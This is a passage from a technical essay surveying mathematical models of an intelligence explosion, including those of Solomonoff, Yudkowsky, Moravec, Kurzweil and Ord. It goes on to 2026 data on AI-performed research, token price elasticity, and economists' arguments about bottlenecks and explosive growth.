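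Good also compared the machine with one person at a time. Thousands of people contribute to a new chip, and a machine that beats each of them separately might still work more slowly than all of them together. Solomonoff allowed for this by setting separate milestones for a machine as capable as one person, one as capable as the whole computer science community, and one many times more capable than that community.

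Vinge compared the faster progress he expected after the first machine to the change from animals to humans. In a passage Sandberg quotes, he observed that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out ideas in their heads. He thought that machines able to run such trials at much higher speeds would bring an equally radical change.

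Felten doubted that better inputs would lead to explosive results. In his second post for Princeton CITP, he showed that chess programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. If intelligence behaves the same way, each new machine may add only a fixed amount of intelligence.

But chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 100 points above another should win 64 per cent of the time, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8. A linear rise in ratings is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning, and Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better. Good's argument depends on how much sooner a better machine would finish designing its successor, which neither scale measures.

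### Doubling times that keep shrinking

Solomonoff expressed the feedback in two equations. Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, x is the computing power a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on machine researchers. Both c and x start at 1.

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation means that spending adds researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. The second means that computing power per dollar grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size would double this power every four years, which was his estimate of the normal pace. A community twice as large would need only two years. Together the equations give

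dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, the community grows in proportion to its own square and becomes infinite at a finite date, however small the spending. If one year's spending at the initial price could buy machines equal to the entire human community, R is 1 and the community becomes infinite after 4.62 years. At a tenth of that spending, this takes 11.11 years, and at a hundredth, 21.51 years. Solving the equation exactly gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Cutting spending a hundredfold delays the date by only 17 years because computing gets cheaper in the meantime.

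Solomonoff's main example was the middle case. He assumed that ten thousand machines, each equal to a human scientist, would cost 100 million dollars, and that somebody would spend 10 million a year on them. He didn't take the infinity literally but thought that the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years. But in his equations, the community passes ten times its original size about fourteen months before the infinity, and a hundred times about six weeks before. Hundredfold growth therefore requires manufacturers to keep building and installing new computers very quickly until almost the end of that period.

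In 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a simpler version on a mailing list for futurists, which Leitl (1996) quoted in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*. Computing power doubles every two years while people do the research. Once the researchers are computer programs, it doubles every two *subjective* years, as the researchers experience time. Each doubling makes them think twice as fast, so the next one takes half as long:

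2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Computing power therefore becomes infinite four years after machine researchers reach human level. Ord uses the same series to explain Solomonoff's model, although Solomonoff started from a doubling time of four years and accounted for spending.

Leitl replied that computers weren't improving so regularly. Memory speed was hardly rising, and he expected progress to stall when chipmakers reached the limits of printing circuits with light. The series also leaves out any work that faster thinking can't speed up. If building each new generation of chips takes three months however quickly the designers think, the doubling time falls towards three months and computing speed never becomes infinite.

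In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky later asked how much Intel's engineers would slow down if they had only computers from 1998, and how much they would speed up with sealed computers from 2018. He thought it would be badly mistaken to expect the old machines to return them to the 1998 rate of progress. This fits the fact that chip designers rely on much besides their computers. Programs that designed chips themselves would depend on the hardware far more, since an old machine would also slow their thinking.

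Moravec found that the total development time for infinitely many generations of computers can be finite even if computers improve more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the first generation takes two years to develop. If the nth generation works n times as fast as the first, a thousand generations take 15 years, a million take 29, and the total grows without limit. If it works n² times as fast, infinitely many generations take only 3.3 years. According to Ord, Moravec found that for the total to be finite, speed must grow slightly faster than n × log n × log(log n) and so on, which is barely faster than n itself.

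Moravec also studied a case in which people keep doing research alongside the machines. His solution, which Sandberg reproduces, becomes infinite exactly one ordinary doubling time after the machines' contribution equals that of the people, or two years with Yudkowsky's doubling time. If the people stop work at that point, the same equation takes 2.9 years. Yudkowsky's series takes four years because his researchers gain speed only at the end of each doubling. Different assumptions about the feedback can therefore change the predicted time by a factor of two, even with the same doubling time.

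### Kurzweil's equations

The model behind Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns comes down to three equations. Kurzweil related computing power per unit cost (V), knowledge of how to build computers (W) and spending (N). With constants c₁ to c₄, his assumptions are:

V = c₁W

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

The third equation makes knowledge the accumulated product of spending and computing power. Substituting the first two into it and dividing by W gives the growth rate of knowledge:

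(1/W) dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)

This rate rises exponentially along with spending. Adding up the growth from a starting value W₀ gives

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

This has an exponential inside an exponential, as Kurzweil intended. The slower formula that he printed in 2001 was

V = C_a(C_b^(C_c t))^(C_d t)

The total exponent in the printed formula grows only as t², because raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents. If the growth rate starts at 20 per cent a year and reaches 40 per cent after ten years, then after 40 years it would be 100 per cent by the printed formula and 320 per cent by the correct solution.

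Kurzweil corrected the form of the solution in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, but Sandberg's survey repeats the version with t². The mistake doesn't affect Kurzweil's forecasts, because he took them from a separate curve he had fitted to the prices and speeds of actual machines.

In 2003, Kurzweil discussed these equations with Vinge and Moravec. He looked for a kind of feedback that would produce a double exponential by itself, and suggested that knowledge grows in proportion to W log W. He compared this to the Internet, which becomes more valuable to each user when the number of users doubles, but not twice as valuable. Kurzweil assumed that the value to each user grows as the logarithm of the number of users, so the total value for n users is proportional to n log n.

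Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, proposed that a network's value grows as n², which Kurzweil considered an overstatement. If knowledge (W) grew at a rate proportional to W², it would become infinite at a finite date. Sandberg shows that a much smaller change, squaring only the logarithm, also turns the double exponential into a mathematical singularity.

Kurzweil tentatively ruled out such a singularity because he doubted that a world with limited resources could produce unlimited knowledge. This is a good reason to expect any equation that reaches infinity to fail eventually. But it doesn't favour W log W over W² before that point, since knowledge could follow either until it neared some limit.

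Ord arrived at the same formula independently. He imagines a population of AI researchers who each become slightly more productive as the population grows, because they learn from one another. If each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of their total number, growth is double exponential. He warns that even a little duplicated work or a growing shortage of easy discoveries would prevent this.

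### Returns to research

Many recent models deal with improvements to AI software, which existing computers can use without waiting for new chips. They often begin with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In the AI version, A is software efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, while a lower value means they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. When β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers can't sustain even exponential growth.

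Once machines do all the research, the amount of labour depends on the software. If a program needs half as many operations to do the same work, the same computers can run twice as many copies. Labour is therefore compute multiplied by efficiency, or L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, this is the general growth equation that Sandberg discusses, dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β in place of his φ. When λ is greater than β, r is above 1 and efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date, because the extra labour from each improvement more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the next.

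A reaches infinity in a finite time for the same reason as in Yudkowsky's series. Every time A doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^(r−1), so each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. That fraction is half when r is 2 and 76 per cent when r is 1.39, and in both cases the times add up to a finite total.

There is little evidence on the value of r. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, taken from work by Chan and colleagues, which give an r of 1.39. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the model reaches infinity after 19 months. Li and colleagues use these numbers only as an illustration, and Chan and colleagues regard the infinity as the point where the model breaks down.

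The letter r has two meanings in this literature, which makes estimates easy to confuse. Ord uses it for the exponent in the growth equation, while Li and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β. Both exceed 1 under the same condition, and with these estimates they are almost equal, at 1.39 and 1.386. But if λ were 0.6 and β were 0.3, Ord's r would be 1.3 and the ratio would be 2.

The explosive result also depends on a surprisingly high λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. In the standard theory that Ord describes, λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time get in one another's way. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and there would be no explosion.

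Solomonoff gave a reason why machines might exceed this limit. Two scientists working independently accomplish about twice as much as one, but two who communicate very well accomplish far more, even though speech conveys little of what each has in mind. The parts of one large machine could share everything in full detail, so he expected its scientific output to grow much faster than its size. His argument fits a single giant machine better than many copies of a language model that exchange written messages, as people do.

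Even a reliable measurement of r would not settle whether growth reaches infinity. Ord shows that this depends on the whole future relationship between ability and progress, and researchers can observe only part of it. A measured value above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but the value could fall later. When an estimate is close to 1, as all of these are, a small error can reverse the prediction.

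Ord adds that these equations describe machine workers that are more efficient, but not necessarily more intelligent. He regards the equations as something of a lower bound, because the machines could also spend part of their effort on making their successors more intelligent.

### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter rounds

Someone has to design, train and test a new AI system before it can do any research. A differential equation leaves out this delay, so each improvement helps with the next one immediately. Ord compares the process to the howl of a microphone near a loudspeaker, which grows in small steps because sound takes time to travel between the two. The time one round of such a loop takes, called the generation time, can be seconds when an AI system rewrites the software tools around a model, months when a laboratory improves pretraining, or decades when the industry develops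 a successor to its most advanced method of printing chips.

If the generation time never falls below some minimum, ability can't become infinite at a finite date. Only a limited number of rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves that infinite growth has two requirements, and that both are needed:

- The generation times must shrink fast enough for infinitely many of them to add up to a finite total.
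- The gains in ability must add up without limit.

Two of his examples show that the size of the gains matters little to this result. In the first, the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, and each round multiplies ability A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after four rounds, which take just over two years, it has 620 digits. A still never becomes infinite, because the total time the rounds take, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … years, grows without limit.

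In the second example, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n units to ability. After 50 years, ability has risen by about 69 units. But the generation times add up to slightly less than 101 years, and by then ability has passed every finite level.

The first example has no singularity, but that would persuade few people to live through it. Ord's theorem describes what the equations allow in the long run and is little help in judging how dangerous the first few years would be. Ord makes a similar point, noting that even if machines only made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

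Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. He discusses a proposal by Eth and Davidson in which each AI system slightly speeds up the training of the next. This could produce infinite growth if it continued forever, but Eth and Davidson don't suppose that it would, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum.

He suggests that ability might instead grow exponentially at first, at the pace of human research. As machines took over the research, each generation would take less time to develop and growth would speed up. Once that time could shrink no further, growth would become exponential again at a much higher rate, then level off at some limit on ability. If each generation doubled ability and took a week, ability would grow by a factor of more than a thousand trillion in a year, so a limit would probably end this phase quickly. That limit could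 lie far below perfect intelligence, since the training data or the possibilities of neural networks might run out first.

A rising growth rate therefore does not prove that a quantity will become infinite by some date. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after that. If this pattern continued, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. Kurzweil printed a formula of this type by mistake.

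An infinity can also come from the choice of measure. METR's time horizon would become infinite if a model never failed at the kind of task METR uses, however long the task. Measured by success rate, the same model would score 100 per cent. As Ord points out, it might still be unable to learn on the job or come up with original ideas, because the tasks don't test those abilities.

### Random timing and the problem of detection

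Smooth equations give a single date for the infinity, but discoveries arrive irregularly, so Li and colleagues modelled progress as a series of separate improvements. Each improvement multiplies ability by the same factor, and the waits between them are random but tend to shorten as ability rises. Randomness doesn't change the condition for an explosion, which is certain to happen at some point if λ exceeds β and never happens otherwise.

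However, the date becomes uncertain, and how uncertain depends on the size of the improvements. The table uses Li and colleagues' formulas and example values, with ability initially growing at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months.

| Gain from each improvement | Average time to the explosion | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 16.7 months | 0.7 months |
| 10 per cent | 17.0 months | 2.3 months |
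| 100 per cent | 19.0 months | 7.0 months |

The timing of the explosion is much less predictable when progress comes from a few large improvements than from many small ones, whose variations average out. The forecast also does not become more precise relative to the time remaining as the explosion approaches. In the last case, the standard deviation is 37 per cent of the average remaining time, whether that average is 19 months or 19 days.

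The estimates of λ and β are also uncertain. If λ might be only slightly larger than β, the explosion could take an extremely long time to arrive. Li and colleagues show that the chance of waiting longer than a given time is then inversely proportional to that time, so multiplying the time by ten divides the chance by ten. The average wait is infinite, even though the explosion is certain to happen eventually.

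They also calculated how soon an observer could tell accelerating improvements from steady ones. If each improvement adds 10 per cent to ability and the observer accepts a 5 per cent risk of error, the observer needs about 29 improvements. By then ability has risen about sixteenfold, and on average 11 of the 17 months before the explosion have passed. If each improvement adds 1 per cent, the observer needs about 129, but they arrive within about six and a half months, when ability has risen less than fourfold.

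This observer sees every improvement as it happens, and knows the original rate and how fast it would rise if progress were accelerating. People outside a laboratory see only published papers and finished products, so they would probably need longer to detect an acceleration.

In an extension of the model, Li and colleagues add a fixed delay before each improvement can help with further research. As Ord's theorem suggests, any such delay prevents ability from becoming infinite in finite time, though growth is still double exponential. With a λ/β ratio of 1.386, the logarithm of ability eventually grows by about 39 per cent during each delay period.

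### Whether scarce compute stops the loop

An AI laboratory needs computers both to run its machine researchers and to test their ideas. If it has ten times as many researchers but can run no more experiments than before, many of them may just be waiting for results. Kurzweil imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times as fast, for whom one year would be like a millennium. That would be true only if their experiments sped up as much as their thinking.

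A small change to the growth equation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that progress depends on both labour and experiments, and that labour accounts for a share s of the exponent λ. Labour grows with the efficiency of the software, while the number of experiments stays fixed. The exponent then becomes

r = 1 + sλ − β

With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, r is above 1 only if labour's share is above 72 per cent. At a share of one half, r is 0.69 and growth is slower than exponential. If progress depended only on experiments, r would be −0.01 and software would improve in almost a straight line, no matter how many machine researchers there were.

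This version still allows researchers to make up for missing experiments by thinking harder. If they couldn't at all, progress would stop accelerating as soon as experiments ran short, whatever the value of λ.

However, the number of experiments need not stay fixed, because better software also reduces the computation each one needs. If a new training method reaches the same result with a tenth of the operations, a laboratory can run ten such experiments on the computers that used to run one. The number of experiments then grows along with labour, and r returns to its original value. More capable researchers could also choose better experiments and stop unpromising ones early.

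As computing power grows, tests on small models take a smaller share of a developer's computers, as long as the models stay the same size. But if researchers can judge an idea only on a model as large as the current leader, and developers always use most of their computers to train that model, every such test will still take a large share. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with scale, which gives some support to this worry. A laboratory that compared the two designs only on small models would have badly underestimated the transformer.

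It would still have picked the right design, though, and by testing at several scales it could have noticed that the advantage was growing. Scaling laws are meant for this kind of extrapolation. Scarce compute therefore seems more likely to slow the loop than to stop it at once. But r may be close to 1, so slowing the loop could be enough to prevent an explosion.

### AI research by machines in 2026

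AI companies have started to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and the figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

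The rise is steep, but it could still speed up research only modestly. Suppose the percentage measures working time and the tasks have to be done one after another. Even if Claude did its 26 per cent instantly, the remaining 74 per cent would take as long as before, and the whole process would be only 1.35 times as fast. Machines would have to do 90 per cent of the work instantly to make it ten times as fast. The gain could be larger if Claude also did useful work that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

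According to Li and colleagues, by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was running coding agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. OpenAI's figure doesn't show how much that work was worth. If a day of an agent's work were worth as much as a day of a person's, the organisation's total labour would be about four times its human labour. If it were worth a tenth as much, the agents would add 31 per cent to its human labour.

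OpenAI also reported that its researchers were running more experiments and giving the agents more complex tasks. It acknowledged that compute had grown over the same period, which makes it hard to tell how much of the change was due to the agents. It also acknowledged that human guidance and various bottlenecks remained important. Li and colleagues conclude that such figures do not measure effective research labour or the returns to it. Measuring these would require knowing how much faster the software improved because of the agents' work.

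The output of machine researchers is easier to see in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain mistakes. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. A model can write papers much faster than people can check and understand them. When later research depends on these checks, the time they take is part of the generation time.

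## From cheap computation to faster economic growth

Falling computing costs could speed up economic growth in three ways. Firms and households can replace other goods and services with computing, such as a flight with a video call. Machines can do people's work, which enlarges the labour force without population growth. Automated research can raise overall productivity by finding better medicines, materials and methods. Economists disagree about all three, largely because they differ on how much the rest of the economy will be held back by work that computers improve slowly or not at all.

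### Quiggin's knife-edge

In *Singularity draft review*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) considered the appeal to Moore's law the only part of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* worth taking seriously. If computers double in power every two years, they improve about a thousandfold in twenty years, and Quiggin thought this could mean two very different things.

Computers might keep doing mostly what they do now, only much faster and at almost no cost. Computing would then contribute less and less to growth, and the rest of the economy would carry on as before. Or digital methods might replace older ones in one industry after another, as they had in photography and music, and each industry would improve as fast as computing once it switched. In communications, he wrote, technical progress had run at 4 or 5 per cent a year for decades, then jumped to 70 per cent around 1990 for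 anything that companies could digitise. A few years of such growth across the whole economy "would make most current economic calculations irrelevant".

Whether total spending on computation rises or falls as its price drops depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each one per cent fall in price. With a constant elasticity of ε, halving the price multiplies the quantity by 2^ε and total spending by 2^(ε−1).

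| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending after one halving of the price | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Spending after five halvings | 0.18 | 1 | 5.7 |
| Spending after ten halvings | 0.03 | 1 | 32 |
| Quantity after ten halvings | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |

Suppose computing starts at 2 per cent of all spending and the economy stays the same size. After the price of computing halves ten times, its share is 0.06 per cent if the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, and 64 per cent if it is 1.5. Computing comes to make up most spending only with the higher elasticity. But the elasticity can't stay at 1.5 indefinitely, because two more halvings would bring the share to 128 per cent.

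With an elasticity of exactly one, the share never changes and growth continues at its usual 3 per cent or so. Quiggin called this a knife-edge, since steady growth requires a single value of the elasticity. He also looked for a reason why the value might stay close to one, and suggested that many problems resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvements in the forecast take exponential growth in computation. (He described such problems as "polynomial" in complexity, and conceded the slip when a reader pointed out that the word means something else.)

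A short calculation supports his suggestion. If q calculations bring a benefit of a × ln(q), one more calculation is worth a/q. Buyers keep buying until this value falls to the price p, so q = a/p. Their total spending pq therefore stays at a whatever the price, which means the elasticity is one. The scaling laws for language models have roughly this logarithmic shape, though customers might value a small cut in error very highly if it lets a model finish a whole job.

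In 2005 Quiggin judged the elasticity to be slightly above one. He was not convinced that the singularity was near, but refused to rule out that information technology would bring unprecedented growth.

He published the review again twice in late 2026. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) explains that a discussion of AI and growth by two other economists had reminded him that he'd already sketched the analysis. His new subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always 20 years away. The November version, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), applies the argument to tokens, the units AI companies use to charge for their models. Tokens had become massively cheaper and demand was growing fast, but he asked whether it would grow fast enough to bring in the revenue that owners of the largest data centres expect. AI will take over the economy if superintelligent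 agents become a reality. If it transforms only a few fields, such as programming and mathematics, society will still benefit, but investors will lose most of their money. Quiggin found the more limited outcome "a bit more plausible" but said nobody could be sure.

### Token prices and spending in 2026

Investors call the high-elasticity case the Jevons paradox, after the English economist William Stanley Jevons. He argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would raise Britain's consumption of coal, because people would find new uses for cheaper power.

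Quiggin's evidence that the paradox was failing came from Kedrosky's *Chart of the Day* (2026), which reported that token prices had fallen 13-fold in a year while spending had flattened, and that the elasticity was falling "ever closer to zero". The data came from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. But OpenRouter's estimates, as given in a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價 支持AI成長展望的經濟理論已失靈* (2026), don't fit that description. The elasticity fell steeply towards one, from 5.5 to 1.6 in the third quarter of 2026 and to 1.2 in the fourth. If it had been near zero, customers would hardly have reacted to lower prices, but OpenRouter's users bought 44 times as many tokens over the year and spent 7.6 times as much.

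An elasticity of 1.2 is just above Quiggin's threshold of 1, so spending on computing still grows as its price falls. Each halving of the price raises spending by 15 per cent, and ten halvings raise it fourfold. Computing would then grow from 2 per cent of the economy to 8 per cent, making it a large industry but not a dominant one.

Data from Ramp, a corporate payment card company, support the same conclusion. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports that token use on Ramp's panel rose 11.1-fold while spending rose 4.7-fold. Growth in token spending then slowed abruptly, from 42 per cent in July to 1.5 per cent across August and September, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Spending in October was 1.65 per cent higher than in September, although the average price had fallen by 21 per cent. If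 both changes cover the same month, usage rose by about 29 per cent and the elasticity was 1.07.

Monthly figures like these can change considerably when the measurement period shifts by a week. UA.News' *Витрати на ШІ-токени зросли лише на 1,5% у серпні-вересні*, a summary of reporting by TechCrunch, puts growth in Ramp's token spending at 8.9 per cent between 23 September and 23 October.

These figures also aren't pure elasticities, because the calculation assumes that only the price changed. Models improved during 2026 and more firms began to use them, which would have raised usage at any price. The early figure of 5.5 therefore probably exaggerates how strongly buyers respond to price. The later figures may understate it. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, reports that companies had learned to set budgets and send simple requests to cheaper models, which lowers spending without any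 loss of interest in AI.

Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026) reports that the top 1 per cent of spenders account for 80 per cent of business spending on AI tools. These firms were paying almost 10,000 dollars per employee in the summer, while the median firm pays 12 to 15 dollars a month. Kharazian doubts that medical practices and car dealers will ever need as many programming agents as technology and finance firms do. Ramp's co-CEO, Eric Glyman, argues that many tasks need only a certain level of intelligence. If accounting needs an IQ of 120, improving a model from 120 to 150 adds little value for an accountant. This is Quiggin's first future, in which computers do the same things more cheaply. But firms in the top tenth spend 600 to 1,000 dollars a month, at least 40 times as much as the median firm, so the median firm's spending could grow a lot if it finds a use for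 AI.

Meanwhile, the price of raw computation was rising. Westenberg, in *Is Compute the New Oil?*, notes that Amazon raised the hourly price of an Nvidia H100 chip from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October. Tokens were still getting cheaper because models had become more efficient and their sellers were competing on price. Higher chip prices are evidence against the idea that demand for computation has run out, although some of that demand comes from AI companies training new models with investors' money.

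### Nordhaus's search for an economic singularity

A few months of token spending is too little evidence to answer a question about the whole economy. Nordhaus, whose record of computing costs goes back to hand calculation, searched decades of American data for signs that growth was about to accelerate sharply. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he argued that the outcome depends on how easily information replaces other goods and inputs. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage rise in the use of one input relative to another for each one per cent fall in its relative price. If it is above one, an input that keeps getting cheaper takes a growing share of spending, and growth accelerates. If it is below one, the inputs that don't get cheaper take a growing share, and growth slows.

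Nordhaus derived several signs that should appear as a singularity approaches. The table lists the main ones.

| Expected sign | American data | Did it appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards the goods whose prices fall fastest | Prices and spending shares | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Productivity since the Second World War | No |
| Capital's share of national income rises towards 100 per cent | Division of income between capital and labour | Yes, but slowly |
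| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Capital stock and output | No |
| Computers, software and similar equipment make up a growing share of capital | Composition of the capital stock | Yes |
| Wages rise faster and faster | Hourly pay | No |

The test on wages fits Nordhaus's model, in which machines replace workers but the remaining workers have so much capital to work with that their pay rises rapidly, even as labour's share of income shrinks.

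He extended the two trends that did appear and found that they would take roughly a century or more to reach a singularity. Capital's share of income can also rise for reasons unrelated to computers, such as weaker competition between firms. But the tests only measure how easily past computers could replace people. A machine able to do whole jobs could quickly make people easier to replace, without the change showing up in the statistics decades ahead.

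The Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited* compares Kurzweil's expectations with American growth from 2002 to 2024 and also finds no visible acceleration since his 2005 book. Growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil, who estimated that computing power per dollar rose 11,200-fold over roughly this period, acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in 2024. GDP barely captures some benefits of computing, such as free online services, but if cheap computation were enough to speed up the economy, an improvement this large should have had some visible effect on growth.

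### Bottlenecks

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explained in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) how rapid progress in some tasks can have so little effect on the economy as a whole. They modeled the economy as a large set of interdependent tasks. Growth may then depend less on the tasks that people have learned to do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

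Suppose that 90 per cent of the work becomes 1,000 times faster and the other 10 per cent doesn't change. A job that used to take 100 hours now takes 0.09 hours for the fast part and 10 hours for the slow part, so the job is done only 9.9 times as fast. Making the fast part a million times faster would raise this to about 10. But if machines could do 99 per cent of the work at 1,000 times the speed, the job would be done 91 times as fast. Once the automated tasks take almost no time, automating another few per cent of the work helps far more than making those tasks even faster.

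This calculation assumes fixed proportions, so that nobody can make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. Economists usually allow for some substitution. If the fast tasks start with a share s of spending, become A times more productive, and have an elasticity of substitution σ with the others, output rises by a factor of

[s × A^(σ−1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ−1))

and by A^s when σ is exactly one. The table applies this to a thousandfold improvement.

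| Elasticity of substitution | Machines improve 20 per cent of the work | Machines improve 90 per cent of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.25 times the output | 9.9 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 61 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 501 times |
| 2 | 201 times | 900 times |

Economists who agree about what AI can do may therefore expect very different growth. If a fifth of the work is automated, estimates range from a 25% gain to a 200-fold rise.

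Elasticity matters less for smaller improvements. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion piece from Oxford, calculates that if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20 per cent of the American and British economies, total output would rise by only 20 per cent. The formula gives 11 per cent with fixed proportions, 15 per cent with an elasticity of one, and the full 20 per cent with an elasticity of two, none of which would look like a singularity. A believer in rapid growth would object that the premise limits AI to a doubling and leaves out care, construction and hospitality.

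Charles Jones has since developed the argument with a less pessimistic conclusion. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electricity, semiconductors and the internet. Jones expects weak links to delay the effects of AI, perhaps for decades. If machines eventually automate nearly all of them, growth could exceed 5 per cent a year. (Jones went on leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic in June 2026, after finishing the article.)

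People also have an incentive to remove bottlenecks. In the example with fixed proportions, the slow tenth of the work ends up taking 99 per cent of the time, so whoever automates part of it can earn a great deal. This makes a permanent bottleneck less likely, unless people prefer a human for the task or some physical process can't go faster.

### Growth modes and an economy of emulated minds

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fits a series of exponential curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 909 years once farming dominated, and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. Growth was about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. If another mode sped up growth by a similar factor, the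 economy would double every 9 to 16 days.

Hanson said that the data only weakly suggest this. Two jumps are very few to generalise from, and estimates of prehistoric output are mostly guesses about population. The 6.3-year doubling time also describes the fitted industrial mode rather than the actual economy. World output grows by roughly 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Starting from this figure would lengthen the predicted doubling time to between five and eight weeks.

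A pattern in past growth doesn't explain what would cause the next jump. Hanson proposed a cause in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an economy of "ems", or emulated minds. An em is a computer model of one particular person's brain, made from a detailed scan and able to do whatever that person could do at a desk. The economy would speed up in several steps:

1. An employer who needs another skilled worker copies an existing em, at little more than the cost of the computer it runs on.
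2. Competition between copies pushes wages down towards the cost of running that computer.
3. Factories no longer have to wait for new workers, so they can expand as fast as they can build more computers and more factories.
4. Output doubles every month or so, by Hanson's estimate.

Ordinary investment has diminishing returns because a second machine is less useful without a second person to operate it. In Hanson's economy, the machines and the workers double together. His argument doesn't require ems to be more intelligent than people or to discover anything, so it avoids most of the disputes about an intelligence explosion.

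Hanson's reasoning about ems (emulated human brains) is also relevant to language models, which already exist, are as easy to copy, and require no brain scanning. But his argument requires a complete substitute for a worker, and language models can do only some of an employee's work, so the need for human labor still limits growth.

### The case for explosive growth

Tom Davidson made the argument most systematically in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy. He defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 per cent a year. He observed that growth had sped up over the past 10,000 years, though not in the richest countries over the last 150. He argued that more output once fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. In the late nineteenth century, families in richer countries began to have fewer children,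 so more output no longer led to more people, and growth settled at a steady rate. Machines that can replace workers would restore this feedback, since more output could pay for more machines, which would produce more ideas.

Davidson's account is consistent with the failure of von Foerster's population forecast, which relied on the same loop and went wrong when birth rates fell. But the account depends heavily on the estimates for early history, and Hanson fitted much the same record with separate steps.

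In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu named three sources of rapid growth: increasing returns from a labour force of machines, the speed at which that labour force could expand, and the large rise in output from automating many tasks in a short time. They considered nine objections and judged most unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. Their open questions included regulation, physical bottlenecks and the pace of automation.

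A standard formula shows what has to be true. Economists often write output as Y = AK^α L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour, A is productivity, and α is about a third. If K doubles and L stays the same, output rises by only 26 per cent. If machines do all the work, L grows along with K and there are no diminishing returns. The economy then grows each year at the rate

growth = (share of output invested) × (output per dollar of capital) − (depreciation)

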